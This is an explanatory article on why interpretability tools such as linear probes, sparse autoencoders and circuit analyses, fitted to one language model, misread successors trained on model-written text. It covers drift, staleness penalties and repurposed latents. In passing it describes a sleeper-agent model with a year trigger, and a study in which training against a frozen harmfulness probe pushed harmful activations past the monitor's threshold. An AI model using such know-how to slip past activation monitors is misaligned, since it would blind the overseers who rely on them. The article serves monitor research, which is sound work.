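# Why interpretability tools can fail on models trained on the outputs of earlier models

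## What do interpretability tools read, and what does it mean to train a model on another model's outputs?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Some of its tools flag dangerous requests to a chatbot. Others split the network's internal state into parts that people can name, or trace which components produced an answer. Researchers fit each tool to one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so strictly speaking it describes only that model. But developers keep replacing their models, and they train the new ones partly on text that earlier models wrote. Whether an old tool still works on a new model depends on what the tool measures and what the new model inherits from the old one.

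### Activations and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, and this vector is the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out normalisation, as

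$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at each position separately. Each layer adds to a running total, so what an early layer writes can stay available to the later ones.

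A feature is a property that the model represents in these vectors, such as the text being in French or the user wanting something harmful. Most tools rest on the assumption that a feature is a direction $\phi$ in activation space and that the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation and list counterexamples.

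Suppose a user prompts a model for a poison recipe. Each of the main tools can provide some information about that prompt, but they support different conclusions.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations along one direction. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Logistic regression then finds a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ for which

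$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

comes out near 1 on the harmful prompts and near 0 on the rest ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). The user picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it.

An even cruder recipe can work. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off harmful behaviour. The experimenters took short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to the question whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation of the "no" group from that of the "yes" group. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random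 positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.)

Developers like probes as monitors because they take little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out for Google's models. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, much more than a single direction needs but under 0.2% of the size of the model they monitor, Llama-3.1-8B. On three benchmarks of harmful content, they reached F1 scores (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84%. The paper tested only that model and did not validate transfer to others.

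A high score shows that information about harmfulness is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it, since later layers may never use it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with harmfulness. On an independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also failed to carry over to another, even with the same model.

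One way to test for use is to delete the direction from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and see whether the model still refuses the poison recipe. If refusals drop off, the deleted information probably mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage other features as well. If they don't, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

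### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labelled prompts. Researchers train this network to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is called a latent, though many papers also call the units features, which blurs the line between a part of the tool and a property of the model. The set has to be large because models seem to pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this, too, is still a hypothesis.

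The best-known early example at scale is from the AI company Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted three SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. For an activation $x$, the strength of latent $i$ and the rebuilt activation are

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

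where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction, meaning that the SAE's output closely matches the activation it received. The second term penalizes every active latent, which keeps most of them at zero. The SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

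Training produces only numbered directions. People or other models label them afterwards by looking at the passages that activate each latent most strongly. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well a proposed description matched the passages on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of the latents they found were for dangerous or criminal content, including producing bioweapons. A user inspects the poison prompt by running its activations through the encoder, listing the active latents and reading their labels.

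An active "dangerous content" latent shows only that the model represents that topic. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring more, noting that knowing about lies is different from lying. Many of their latents responded both to concrete instances and to abstract discussion of the same thing, such as insecure code and an essay about insecure code. A toxicology exam question might well activate the same latent as a poisoner's request. The absence of an active latent means even less, because the SAEs were incomplete. Templeton and colleagues reported only that the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

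In a later model, the directions may no longer match the activations, and the labels, which someone wrote after observing the earlier model, may no longer describe what activates each latent.

### Circuit analyses

A circuit is the set of model components and connections that carries out a particular task, such as refusing the poison prompt. Neither a probe nor an SAE shows how the model gets from that prompt to a refusal. Researchers usually represent the model's whole computation as a graph, in which the nodes are attention heads, MLP blocks or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a small part of that graph.

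Researchers find circuits by intervening on a model's activations. To study refusals, they might pair the poison prompt with a similar but harmless one that asks for a cake recipe, and measure how much higher the model scores "Sorry" than "Sure" as its next word. In activation patching, they rerun the poison prompt but replace one component's activation with its value from the cake prompt. If the preference for "Sorry" shrinks, that component contributes to the refusal. Some automated methods test each edge between components this way and discard those whose effect falls below a threshold. Others use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, which is much faster but less exact.

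This version involves no training. It produces a list of components in one model, such as a particular head in layer 12 and an MLP block in layer 15. In a newer approach, researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of sparse units similar to SAE latents, and then trace how one unit influences another on a single prompt. This analysis also depends on how well the substitute matches the original blocks.

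A circuit supports a causal claim, which is stronger than the claim a probe or a latent supports on its own. The claim still applies only to the prompts that the researchers tested, and it is rarely complete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of behavioural variance. The model may also have other routes to the same refusal that nobody has found.

### Four ways in which one model's outputs train another

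The most direct way is further training on sampled text. One model writes a corpus, and another learns to predict that corpus token by token, exactly as it would with human writing. Self-consuming training repeats this, so that each model trains on text from the model before it. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, define the loop as

$$p^{(t)} = \mathcal{A}\big(p^{(t-1)};\, \tilde{D}^{(t)}\big), \qquad \tilde{D}^{(t)} \sim p^{(t-1)},$$

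where $p^{(t)}$ is the model of generation $t$, $\tilde{D}^{(t)}$ is the text that its predecessor wrote, and $\mathcal{A}$ stands for a fixed amount of continued training. Generation 0 is the original model, which learned from human text. Any further training changes a model somewhat, so Gupte and colleagues run a matched control alongside, a second line of models that gets the same amount of training on fresh human-written text.

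Model collapse is the gradual narrowing of what models produce when each model is trained on the outputs of the one before it. Rare words, facts and styles appear too seldom in those outputs, so the next model learns them less well and produces them even less often.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. Where the student only gets sampled text, this amounts to the method just described. The version with probabilities passes on much more. At every position the student compares its whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, $p_S$, with the teacher's, $p_T$, and training reduces a distance such as

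$$\sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. A sampled token reveals one choice that the teacher made, whereas the distribution also reveals how close every alternative came, often over a hundred thousand of them or more.

Developers can also generate many answers from a model and train only on those that pass a check. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an example. The team had a model answer writing tasks with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and kept a response only if a program confirmed that it met all of them. The team used these responses in pre-training, the long first stage of training, but the same filter is common in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. Most of the team's synthetic data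 was not checked for correctness in this way. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts. It tries a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. Because the scores come from outside the model, training can push it towards behaviour it rarely showed before. The K2 Team trained five experts this way from one checkpoint of their largest model, for domains such as search and tool use, and then merged the experts' weights into one model.

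### How much of the training data is synthetic

Developers who publish figures report that much of their pre-training data is synthetic. The K2 Team count about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in theirs. Four of their six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which would make the synthetic share a little under half. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion.

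These figures don't mean that the developers run a self-consuming loop. About 6.5 trillion of the Trinity tokens are web text that a model rephrased, so people supplied much of the content. The K2 Team generated its synthetic text mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and mixed it with ordinary web pages and code. Gupte and colleagues train each synthetic generation only on text from its direct predecessor. This isolates the effect they want to measure, but it is more extreme than the training either technical report describes.

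### Inherited weights or shared data

A later model can start from the earlier model's weights, or it can start from random weights and share only data with the earlier model. For an interpretability tool, this choice matters more than the choice among the four training methods. Sampled text, distillation and filtered answers work with either starting point. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts always continues from existing weights, because the developer updates the same model that makes the attempts.

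When a successor starts from its predecessor's weights, the two models are identical at first, so every probe, SAE and circuit built for the predecessor fits both equally well. Training then moves the successor's activations, and the question is how far and in which directions. The loop that Gupte and colleagues study works this way, as do the later stages of the K2-Horizon models, each of which starts from the previous stage's checkpoint.

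A model trained from fresh weights has no such starting point. It may well learn to represent harmfulness, but not necessarily with the same direction. Some researchers hold that independently trained models converge on similar representations anyway. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that computational patterns recur across models, but weaker evidence that representations converge, since recent studies have found the measured similarities to be fragile. It seems safest to expect to have to locate the feature again.

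K2-Horizon 32B shows how easily a user could miss this. Its training text included about 800 billion tokens of mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B. Its developers also copied Qwen3-32B's depth and width, so activations in both models are 5,120 numbers long. A harmfulness probe from Qwen3-32B would therefore run on the K2 model without an error and return a score for the poison prompt. But the K2 model started from its own random weights, so the user would have no reason to trust that score without first testing the probe on the K2 model with labelled prompts.

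## Why would a tool fitted to one model misread the next?

A probe's direction and threshold, and a sparse autoencoder's latents and their labels, all come from one model's activations, and further training can put any of them out of date. At least five things can go wrong:

- The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotates, while the old probe keeps measuring along the old one.
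- The activations shift, so that a fixed threshold ends up in the wrong place, although the two classes are as easy to separate as before.
- Information that used to sit in one latent spreads over many.
- The model loses the information, and no tool can recover it from the activations.
- A latent still becomes active, but on different text, so its label is now wrong.

The repair depends on which of these has happened. A shift needs only a new threshold and a rotation needs a new direction, but no change to the tool can recover lost information. The old tool's output often doesn't show which has happened.

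### A probe on a changed model

Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts scores around −1 and harmful prompts scores around +1. Both groups scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 0. To get the AUC, pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random and subtract the scores. The difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive. In general, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives,

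$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Here $d' = 2$, so the AUC is about 0.92.

Now suppose further training rotates the line between the two class means by an angle $\theta$, while the noise stays equal in every direction. A frozen probe, one used unchanged, still measures along its old direction, where the separation is now $2\cos\theta$. A 30-degree rotation does little harm, leaving an AUC of 0.89, but a 60-degree rotation halves the separation to 1 and lowers the AUC to 0.76. At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance, and beyond that it ranks prompts backwards.

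The table compares this rotation with two other changes. The threshold stays at 0 in each case, and the last column gives the AUC of a probe fitted to the later model.

| Change in the later model | AUC of frozen probe | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | AUC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Class direction rotates by 60° | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 0.92 |
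| Both means shift by −1.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.92 |
| Noise doubles in every direction | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |

The shift puts the means at −0.5 and −2.5, both below the threshold. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the probe now misses more than two thirds of the harmful prompts. A developer who tracked only AUC wouldn't notice the problem, and one who tracked only the number of alarms might take the drop for good news. Moving the threshold to −1.5 restores the original error rates. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which training penalised a model for its score on a frozen harmfulness probe, and the harmful activations moved to the harmless side of the threshold while remaining separable from the harmless ones.

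Doubling the noise is a simple example of lost information because the classes now overlap more in every direction. The frozen probe gives exactly the same figures as it did after the rotation. Telling the two cases apart requires fitting a new probe on the later model's activations and checking whether the AUC returns to 0.92, as it would after the rotation.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this check after single rounds of fine-tuning. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of what the frozen ones had lost, so the information in those models had mostly moved. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that small models lost information when trained to bring their activations closer to reconstructions of those same activations. Even newly fitted probes failed to recover facts that a probe had recovered earlier, although the models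 predicted text as well as before.

That experiment used an unusual training objective, so it is weak evidence about training on model-written text. Model collapse could plausibly cause similar losses of information, since representing a rare topic is less useful in a model that no longer writes about it. But if a new linear probe failed, that would not prove the information was gone, because it might be at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

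### Why the angle alone is a poor guide

Rotation is harder to monitor than the calculation above suggests, because the cosine of the angle doesn't closely predict the loss in real models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared base models with successors trained from them and found that the line between the class means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees with almost no loss of AUC. In the distilled successors, a frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, while the cosine predicts 82% to 86%.

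One likely reason is that a probe doesn't have to point along the line between the class means. Logistic regression also avoids directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. The line between the means can then rotate without bringing the classes closer together along the probe's direction, because movement at right angles to the probe's weight vector doesn't change its score. For example, if the difference between the means changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), it rotates by 37 degrees, but the means remain 2 apart for a probe that uses only the first coordinate.

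Drift can also involve more than rotation. In a continued-training experiment, Dingeto fitted a map from a model's later activations back to its earlier ones, so that the old probe worked again. A rotation-only map undid about half of the drift, and the rest required stretching or squeezing some directions relative to others.

### The cost of a frozen dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is harder to analyse than a probe, because each latent switches on and off. Gupte and colleagues therefore work out the mathematics for a simpler device, a linear autoencoder, which has no switches and no penalty on active latents. It keeps $k$ directions of the activation and discards the rest. If the activations $h$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $P$ is the projection onto the directions it keeps, its average reconstruction error is

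$$\mathcal{L}(P;\Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Ph\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P)\,\Sigma\big].$$

This is simply the variance in the discarded directions. The best choice is therefore to keep the $k$ directions with the most variance.

Let $P^{(0)}$ be the best projection for the original model and $P^{(t)}$ the best one for generation $t$. Gupte and colleagues define the staleness penalty as the frozen autoencoder's error minus the adapted one's:

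$$S(t) = \mathcal{L}\big(P^{(0)};\Sigma^{(t)}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(P^{(t)};\Sigma^{(t)}\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

In a two-dimensional example, activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and an autoencoder keeps one direction. On the original model it keeps the axis with variance 4, and its error is 1. Training then rotates the pattern by 30 degrees. An adapted autoencoder rotates with it and still has an error of 1. The frozen one captures $4\cos^2 30° + 1\sin^2 30° = 3.25$ of the total variance of 5, which leaves an error of 1.75 and a staleness penalty of $1.75 - 1 = 0.75$.

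In more dimensions the penalty depends on where the old directions end up. Write $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ for the later model's variances in order of size, and $\Theta$ for the angles between the old and the new best subspace. Then

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2 \;\le\; S(t) \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared sines of those angles. In the two-dimensional example both bounds equal $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Add a third direction with variance 2, and the bounds for the same rotation become 0.5 and 0.75. The penalty is 0.5 if the frozen direction now leans towards the one with variance 2, and 0.75 if it leans towards the one with variance 1. A frozen dictionary loses less when what it captures by mistake is almost as variable as what it misses.

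The penalty grows with the squared sine of the rotation angle, so it starts small and then rises quickly. In the two-dimensional example, a 10-degree rotation gives a penalty of 0.09, about an eighth of the penalty at 30 degrees. A small gap between $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_{k+1}$ can keep the penalty small, but it also lets a slight change in the covariance produce a large rotation, because the directions just inside and just outside the subspace have nearly equal variance.

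Suppose a model trained on synthetic text has rotated by 30 degrees and its matched control, trained on human text, by 10. By the same arithmetic, the frozen autoencoder's errors are 1.75 and 1.09, a gap of 0.66. Adapted autoencoders bring both errors to 1.00, which shows that the gap came from the old dictionary. If part of the gap had remained, the synthetic model's activations would have become harder to reconstruct with any dictionary of that size. The gap can close even when the activations have moved, as they have in this example.

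### Growth without staleness

Reconstruction error can rise even when a dictionary is not stale. Suppose each generation adds 1 to the variance in both directions, without any rotation. After five generations the variances are 9 and 6, and the frozen autoencoder's error has grown from 1 to 6. An adapted autoencoder would keep the same direction and have the same error, so the staleness penalty is zero.

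Uneven growth, by contrast, can change which axis is best to keep without moving either axis. If the variances go from 4 and 1 to 4 and 5, the best axis switches from the first to the second. The frozen error is 5 and the adapted error is 4, so the penalty is 1.

Equal growth can still disturb a real SAE, because its latents switch on at fixed levels. Gupte and colleagues give the example of a coordinate that counts as active when its size exceeds 2. If its variance is 1, it is active on about 5% of tokens, and if the variance grows to 4, it is active on 32%. An SAE that used to describe each token with a few latents would now use many, even though no direction had rotated. Gupte and colleagues don't think this explains their own measurements, because adapting the SAEs reduced the excess of active latents, whereas in the linear model adaptation would leave the dictionary unchanged after equal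 growth.

Switching also helps to explain how an SAE's latents can change much more than the activations seem to. If a latent switches on at 1, an input that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 changes its output from 1.05 to 0. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task. In a late layer, the activations before and after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The latents that a frozen SAE computed from them had a similarity of about 0.56.

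However, the activations had probably moved more than a reader would guess from the cosine of 0.96. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and the difference between two vectors of equal length at that angle is 28% as long as either vector. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the cosine of raw activations and hide movement in the others. For this reason, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does not interpret raw cosines.

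### How errors can build up over generations

So far each example has compared two models. To show how repeated training could move the subspace further each time, Gupte and colleagues use a toy model in which each generation is nothing but a normal distribution of activations. Each new generation draws $n$ samples from its predecessor, measures their covariance, and adds a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With unlimited samples, the covariance after $t$ generations is

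$$\Sigma^{(t)} = \Sigma^{(0)} + t\sigma^2 I,$$

which is the harmless kind of growth.

With a finite sample, the measured covariance is slightly wrong, and by different amounts in different directions. This turns the directions of greatest variance a little. The next generation samples from the distorted distribution and adds an error of its own, and nothing in the loop pulls the result back towards the original. If $E^{(t)}$ is the accumulated error and $\epsilon$ the relative sampling error in one generation, then with high probability

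$$\lVert E^{(t)}\rVert \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,\lVert E^{(t-1)}\rVert + \epsilon\,\big(\lambda_1^{(0)} + t\sigma^2\big),$$

with $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measuring the largest error in any direction.

If the variances again start at 4 and 1 and each grow by 1 per generation, and $\epsilon$ is 5%, the accumulated error is at most 0.25 after one generation, 0.56 after two and 1.91 after five. The two true variances stay 3 apart. An error of 0.25 can turn the leading direction by at most about 5 degrees, but an error of 1.91 is large enough to swap the two directions. These are upper limits, and errors from successive rounds can partly cancel. Halving $\epsilon$ requires a sample about four times as large.

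Successive models trained on human text are also subject to sampling error. But each round samples the same human source again, so an unrepresentative sample in one round does not affect the next round's data.

Gupte and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that language models drift for this reason. In practice, each generation trains on sampled text, and many steps of gradient descent separate that text from the new activations. The linear autoencoder is also a simplification. The example shows what can happen to a frozen dictionary, but it does not show that this must happen or explain why some layers should drift more than others. Explaining that requires measurements such as the five-generation experiment that Gupte and colleagues ran on two real models.

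### Perfect reconstruction with scattered features

Low reconstruction error after a user adapts the dictionary does not guarantee that the tool is repaired. In the linear model, reconstruction depends only on which subspace the autoencoder keeps, but a person who inspects latents relies on the particular axes within that subspace.

Take two latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and suppose that $z_1$ alone separates harmful from harmless prompts, with means at +1 and −1 and unit noise in both latents. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

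$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new latents span the same plane and produce exactly the same reconstruction for every input. A probe that uses both can undo the rotation, so its AUC is still 0.92. But each latent alone now has its class means only 1.41 apart and an AUC of 0.84. If the signal were spread evenly over 16 latents, no single one would do better than 0.64, and a person looking for "the harmfulness latent" would not find one. (For the rotated latent $z_2'$, a low value indicates harm, so its sign has to be flipped first.)

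In a real SAE, the penalty on active latents discourages this kind of scattering, because mixing two features usually makes both latents active where one would have been enough. In the linear autoencoder, all choices of axes are equally good, so that example shows only that low reconstruction error cannot rule out scattering. Gupte and colleagues report low error together with scattering in the smaller of their two models, but not consistently in the larger one.

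### A latent that fires on different text

A latent that responds strongly to something new is harder to notice than scattering. Scattering would weaken the signal, but here the SAE's output looks normal. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents by comparing base models with their chat versions, another case of a single update. SAEs fitted to the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 9% worse. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed clearly, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 10% to 50%.

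They then examined refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Using one base-model SAE, they measured how much more active each latent was on harmful than on harmless instructions, in both the base model and the chat model. The 64 latents with the largest differences in each model had only 5 in common. When they combined the chat model's 64 latents into one direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 latents lowered it only to about 70%. Chat training had apparently added latents to the refusal mechanism that had not stood out on harmful prompts before.

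Someone inspecting the poison prompt from the previous section might read a latent's old label, which describes some unrelated subject, even though the latent now contributes to the refusal. Or they might look for the latents that used to activate on harmful requests and find them inactive.

It is less clear that the latents changed meaning. Galichin and colleagues describe the change as existing concepts becoming active in new contexts. If so, an old label could still be correct but leave out the new use. They did not test the labels. The experimenters also gave the two models the instructions in different formats and took the activations at different tokens (the end of the chat template in one, a line break in the other). This may account for some of the difference between the two sets of 64.

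### Models that start from different random weights

All of these failures assume that the later model inherited the earlier one's weights. Without them, even the coordinates have no common meaning.

To see why, take a trained model and rotate every activation by the same rotation $R$, so that $h' = Rh$. Then change each weight matrix $W$ that takes activations as input to $W' = WR^\top$. The product is the same as before,

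$$W'h' = WR^\top R h = Wh,$$

and if the matrices that write to the activations rotate as well, the two models produce identical outputs for every prompt (leaving out normalisation, as before). There are endlessly many such versions of any model. Which one training arrives at depends on the random starting weights. Training on a teacher's outputs can't settle the choice, since every version gives the same outputs.

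A probe from one version is nearly useless on another. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the width that Qwen3-32B and K2-Horizon 32B share, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. A probe's separation would therefore fall from 2 to 0.03, for an AUC of 0.51. A similarity measure based only on the distances between prompts would still show a perfect match, because rotation doesn't change those distances.

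Experiments support this. Dingeto tested probes across six pairs of models trained from different random seeds, and the probes performed at chance on all six. The sleeper-agent directions that MacDiarmid and others found carried over between agents built on the same base model, but not to agents built on a different one.

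## Do sparse autoencoder features survive successive rounds of training?

After a single update, a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually still reconstructs the model's activations fairly well, but it is much less certain that its latents still describe the same things. Only Gupte and colleagues have followed SAEs through several generations of self-consuming training. In their experiment, the frozen SAEs fell steadily further behind a matched control. Training the SAEs further restored most of the reconstruction, but in one of the two models, information that a few latents used to carry remained spread across many.

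### One round of chat training

Researchers first studied this kind of transfer with chat training, which turns a base model that only continues text into one that answers users. In 2024 they found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could reconstruct the chat versions' activations, and that substituting these reconstructions did little harm to the models' predictions. The SAEs failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, those with extremely large activations. They also failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

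Galichin and colleagues ran the test on six newer models and separated two causes of the loss. They fitted SAEs to the base models, using 65,536 latents with 100 active on each token. Switching from general web text to chat conversations while keeping the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. So a developer who tests an old SAE on a new model with new kinds of prompts may blame the model for a loss that comes mostly from the prompts. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in their original training data.

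Even where the SAE still reconstructed activations well, it often used different latents to do so. With 100 active latents in each model, the 10% to 50% overlap from the previous section means that the two models shared between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues measured the overlap on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the models differed most, so it is probably higher on other tokens. On the measured tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so the SAE captured a good part of what chat training had changed.

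The refusal experiment in Gemma-2-2B gives the clearest sign that latents can take on a new role. Only 5 of the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions before chat training were still in the top 64 afterward. Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, as a weighted sum of latent directions. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction when they picked the 64 latents using the chat model, and 0.34 when they used the base model. Adding the direction built from the chat model's latents to the activations made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the one built from the base model's latents made it refuse fewer than 5%.

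The old dictionary contained the latents picked using the chat model, but they described the new behaviour incompletely. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of transfer on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model transferred to an instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested.

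### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning resembles self-consuming training more closely, because the model learns from its own attempts. *SAEPO* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-1.7B with an SAE fitted to the base model. The experimenters fed the same mathematics and programming answers to the model before and after reinforcement learning, so any difference came from the weights. On mathematics, the average cosine between activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940. If every activation had the average cosine, the share of its squared length outside the direction of its reconstruction would have grown from about 8% to 12% or 13%. On programming, the cosine fell less, from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949.

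In the same test, 94% to 97% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a latent can be active as often as before but on different tokens. The result is compatible with the low overlap Galichin and colleagues found when they compared latents token by token.

In Chopra's fine-tuning experiment on Gemma 3 1B, latents changed more in later layers, and much of the change came early in training. The latent similarity of 0.56 after training on logical reasoning, mentioned in the previous section, was for layer 22. It was 0.83 in layer 13 and 0.87 in layer 7. Training on mathematics or on safety data gave about 0.71 in layer 22 and 0.9 in layer 7. After the first 400 examples, the similarity in layer 22 had already fallen to between 0.74 and 0.79 on these three tasks, and 50 examples of tool use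 lowered it to 0.87. Chopra measured the latents on held-out examples from the task used for fine-tuning, where one would expect the largest changes.

With enough training, an SAE can fail even at reconstruction on a model that inherited its weights from an earlier one. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to Pythia-160M at the end of pretraining failed on checkpoints from early in the same run. This is an extreme case, because the experimenters applied the SAE backwards in time and the early checkpoints were barely trained.

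### Compressed models

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that the model takes less compute to run. In the two studies below, the model is not trained after pruning, so they show how a change in weights can affect an SAE without any new data. One of them also compares the old SAE with a new one trained from scratch, which the five-generation study does not do. All three papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

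Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, an SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations, and a new one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The new SAE was not clearly better at separating concepts. The team ran six tests of whether intervening on latents can change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate without changing others. The new SAE did better on the three tests about cities, and the old one did better on the three about laureates. The old SAE came from Gemma Scope, a public collection released by Google, while the team trained the new one themselves, so part of the difference may be due to how well each SAE was made.

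Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, extended this work to four models and three pruning methods. They derived an upper limit on a frozen SAE's error that rises with

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $x$ is the layer's input. A small weight can matter a lot if its input is usually large. The crudest of the three methods, magnitude pruning, ignores the inputs and removes the smallest weights, and it did the most damage to the SAEs.

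It also showed that an SAE can look fine on a reconstruction score while doing much worse on other tests. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered a score for how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's output replaces the activation, but only from 0.989 to 0.964. Explained variance fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Scores fell proportionally much more on two tests that switch off chosen latents to see whether a particular concept disappears, from 0.305 to 0.130 on one and from 0.042 to 0.009 on the other. Both tests are explained with the five-generation study, which also uses them.

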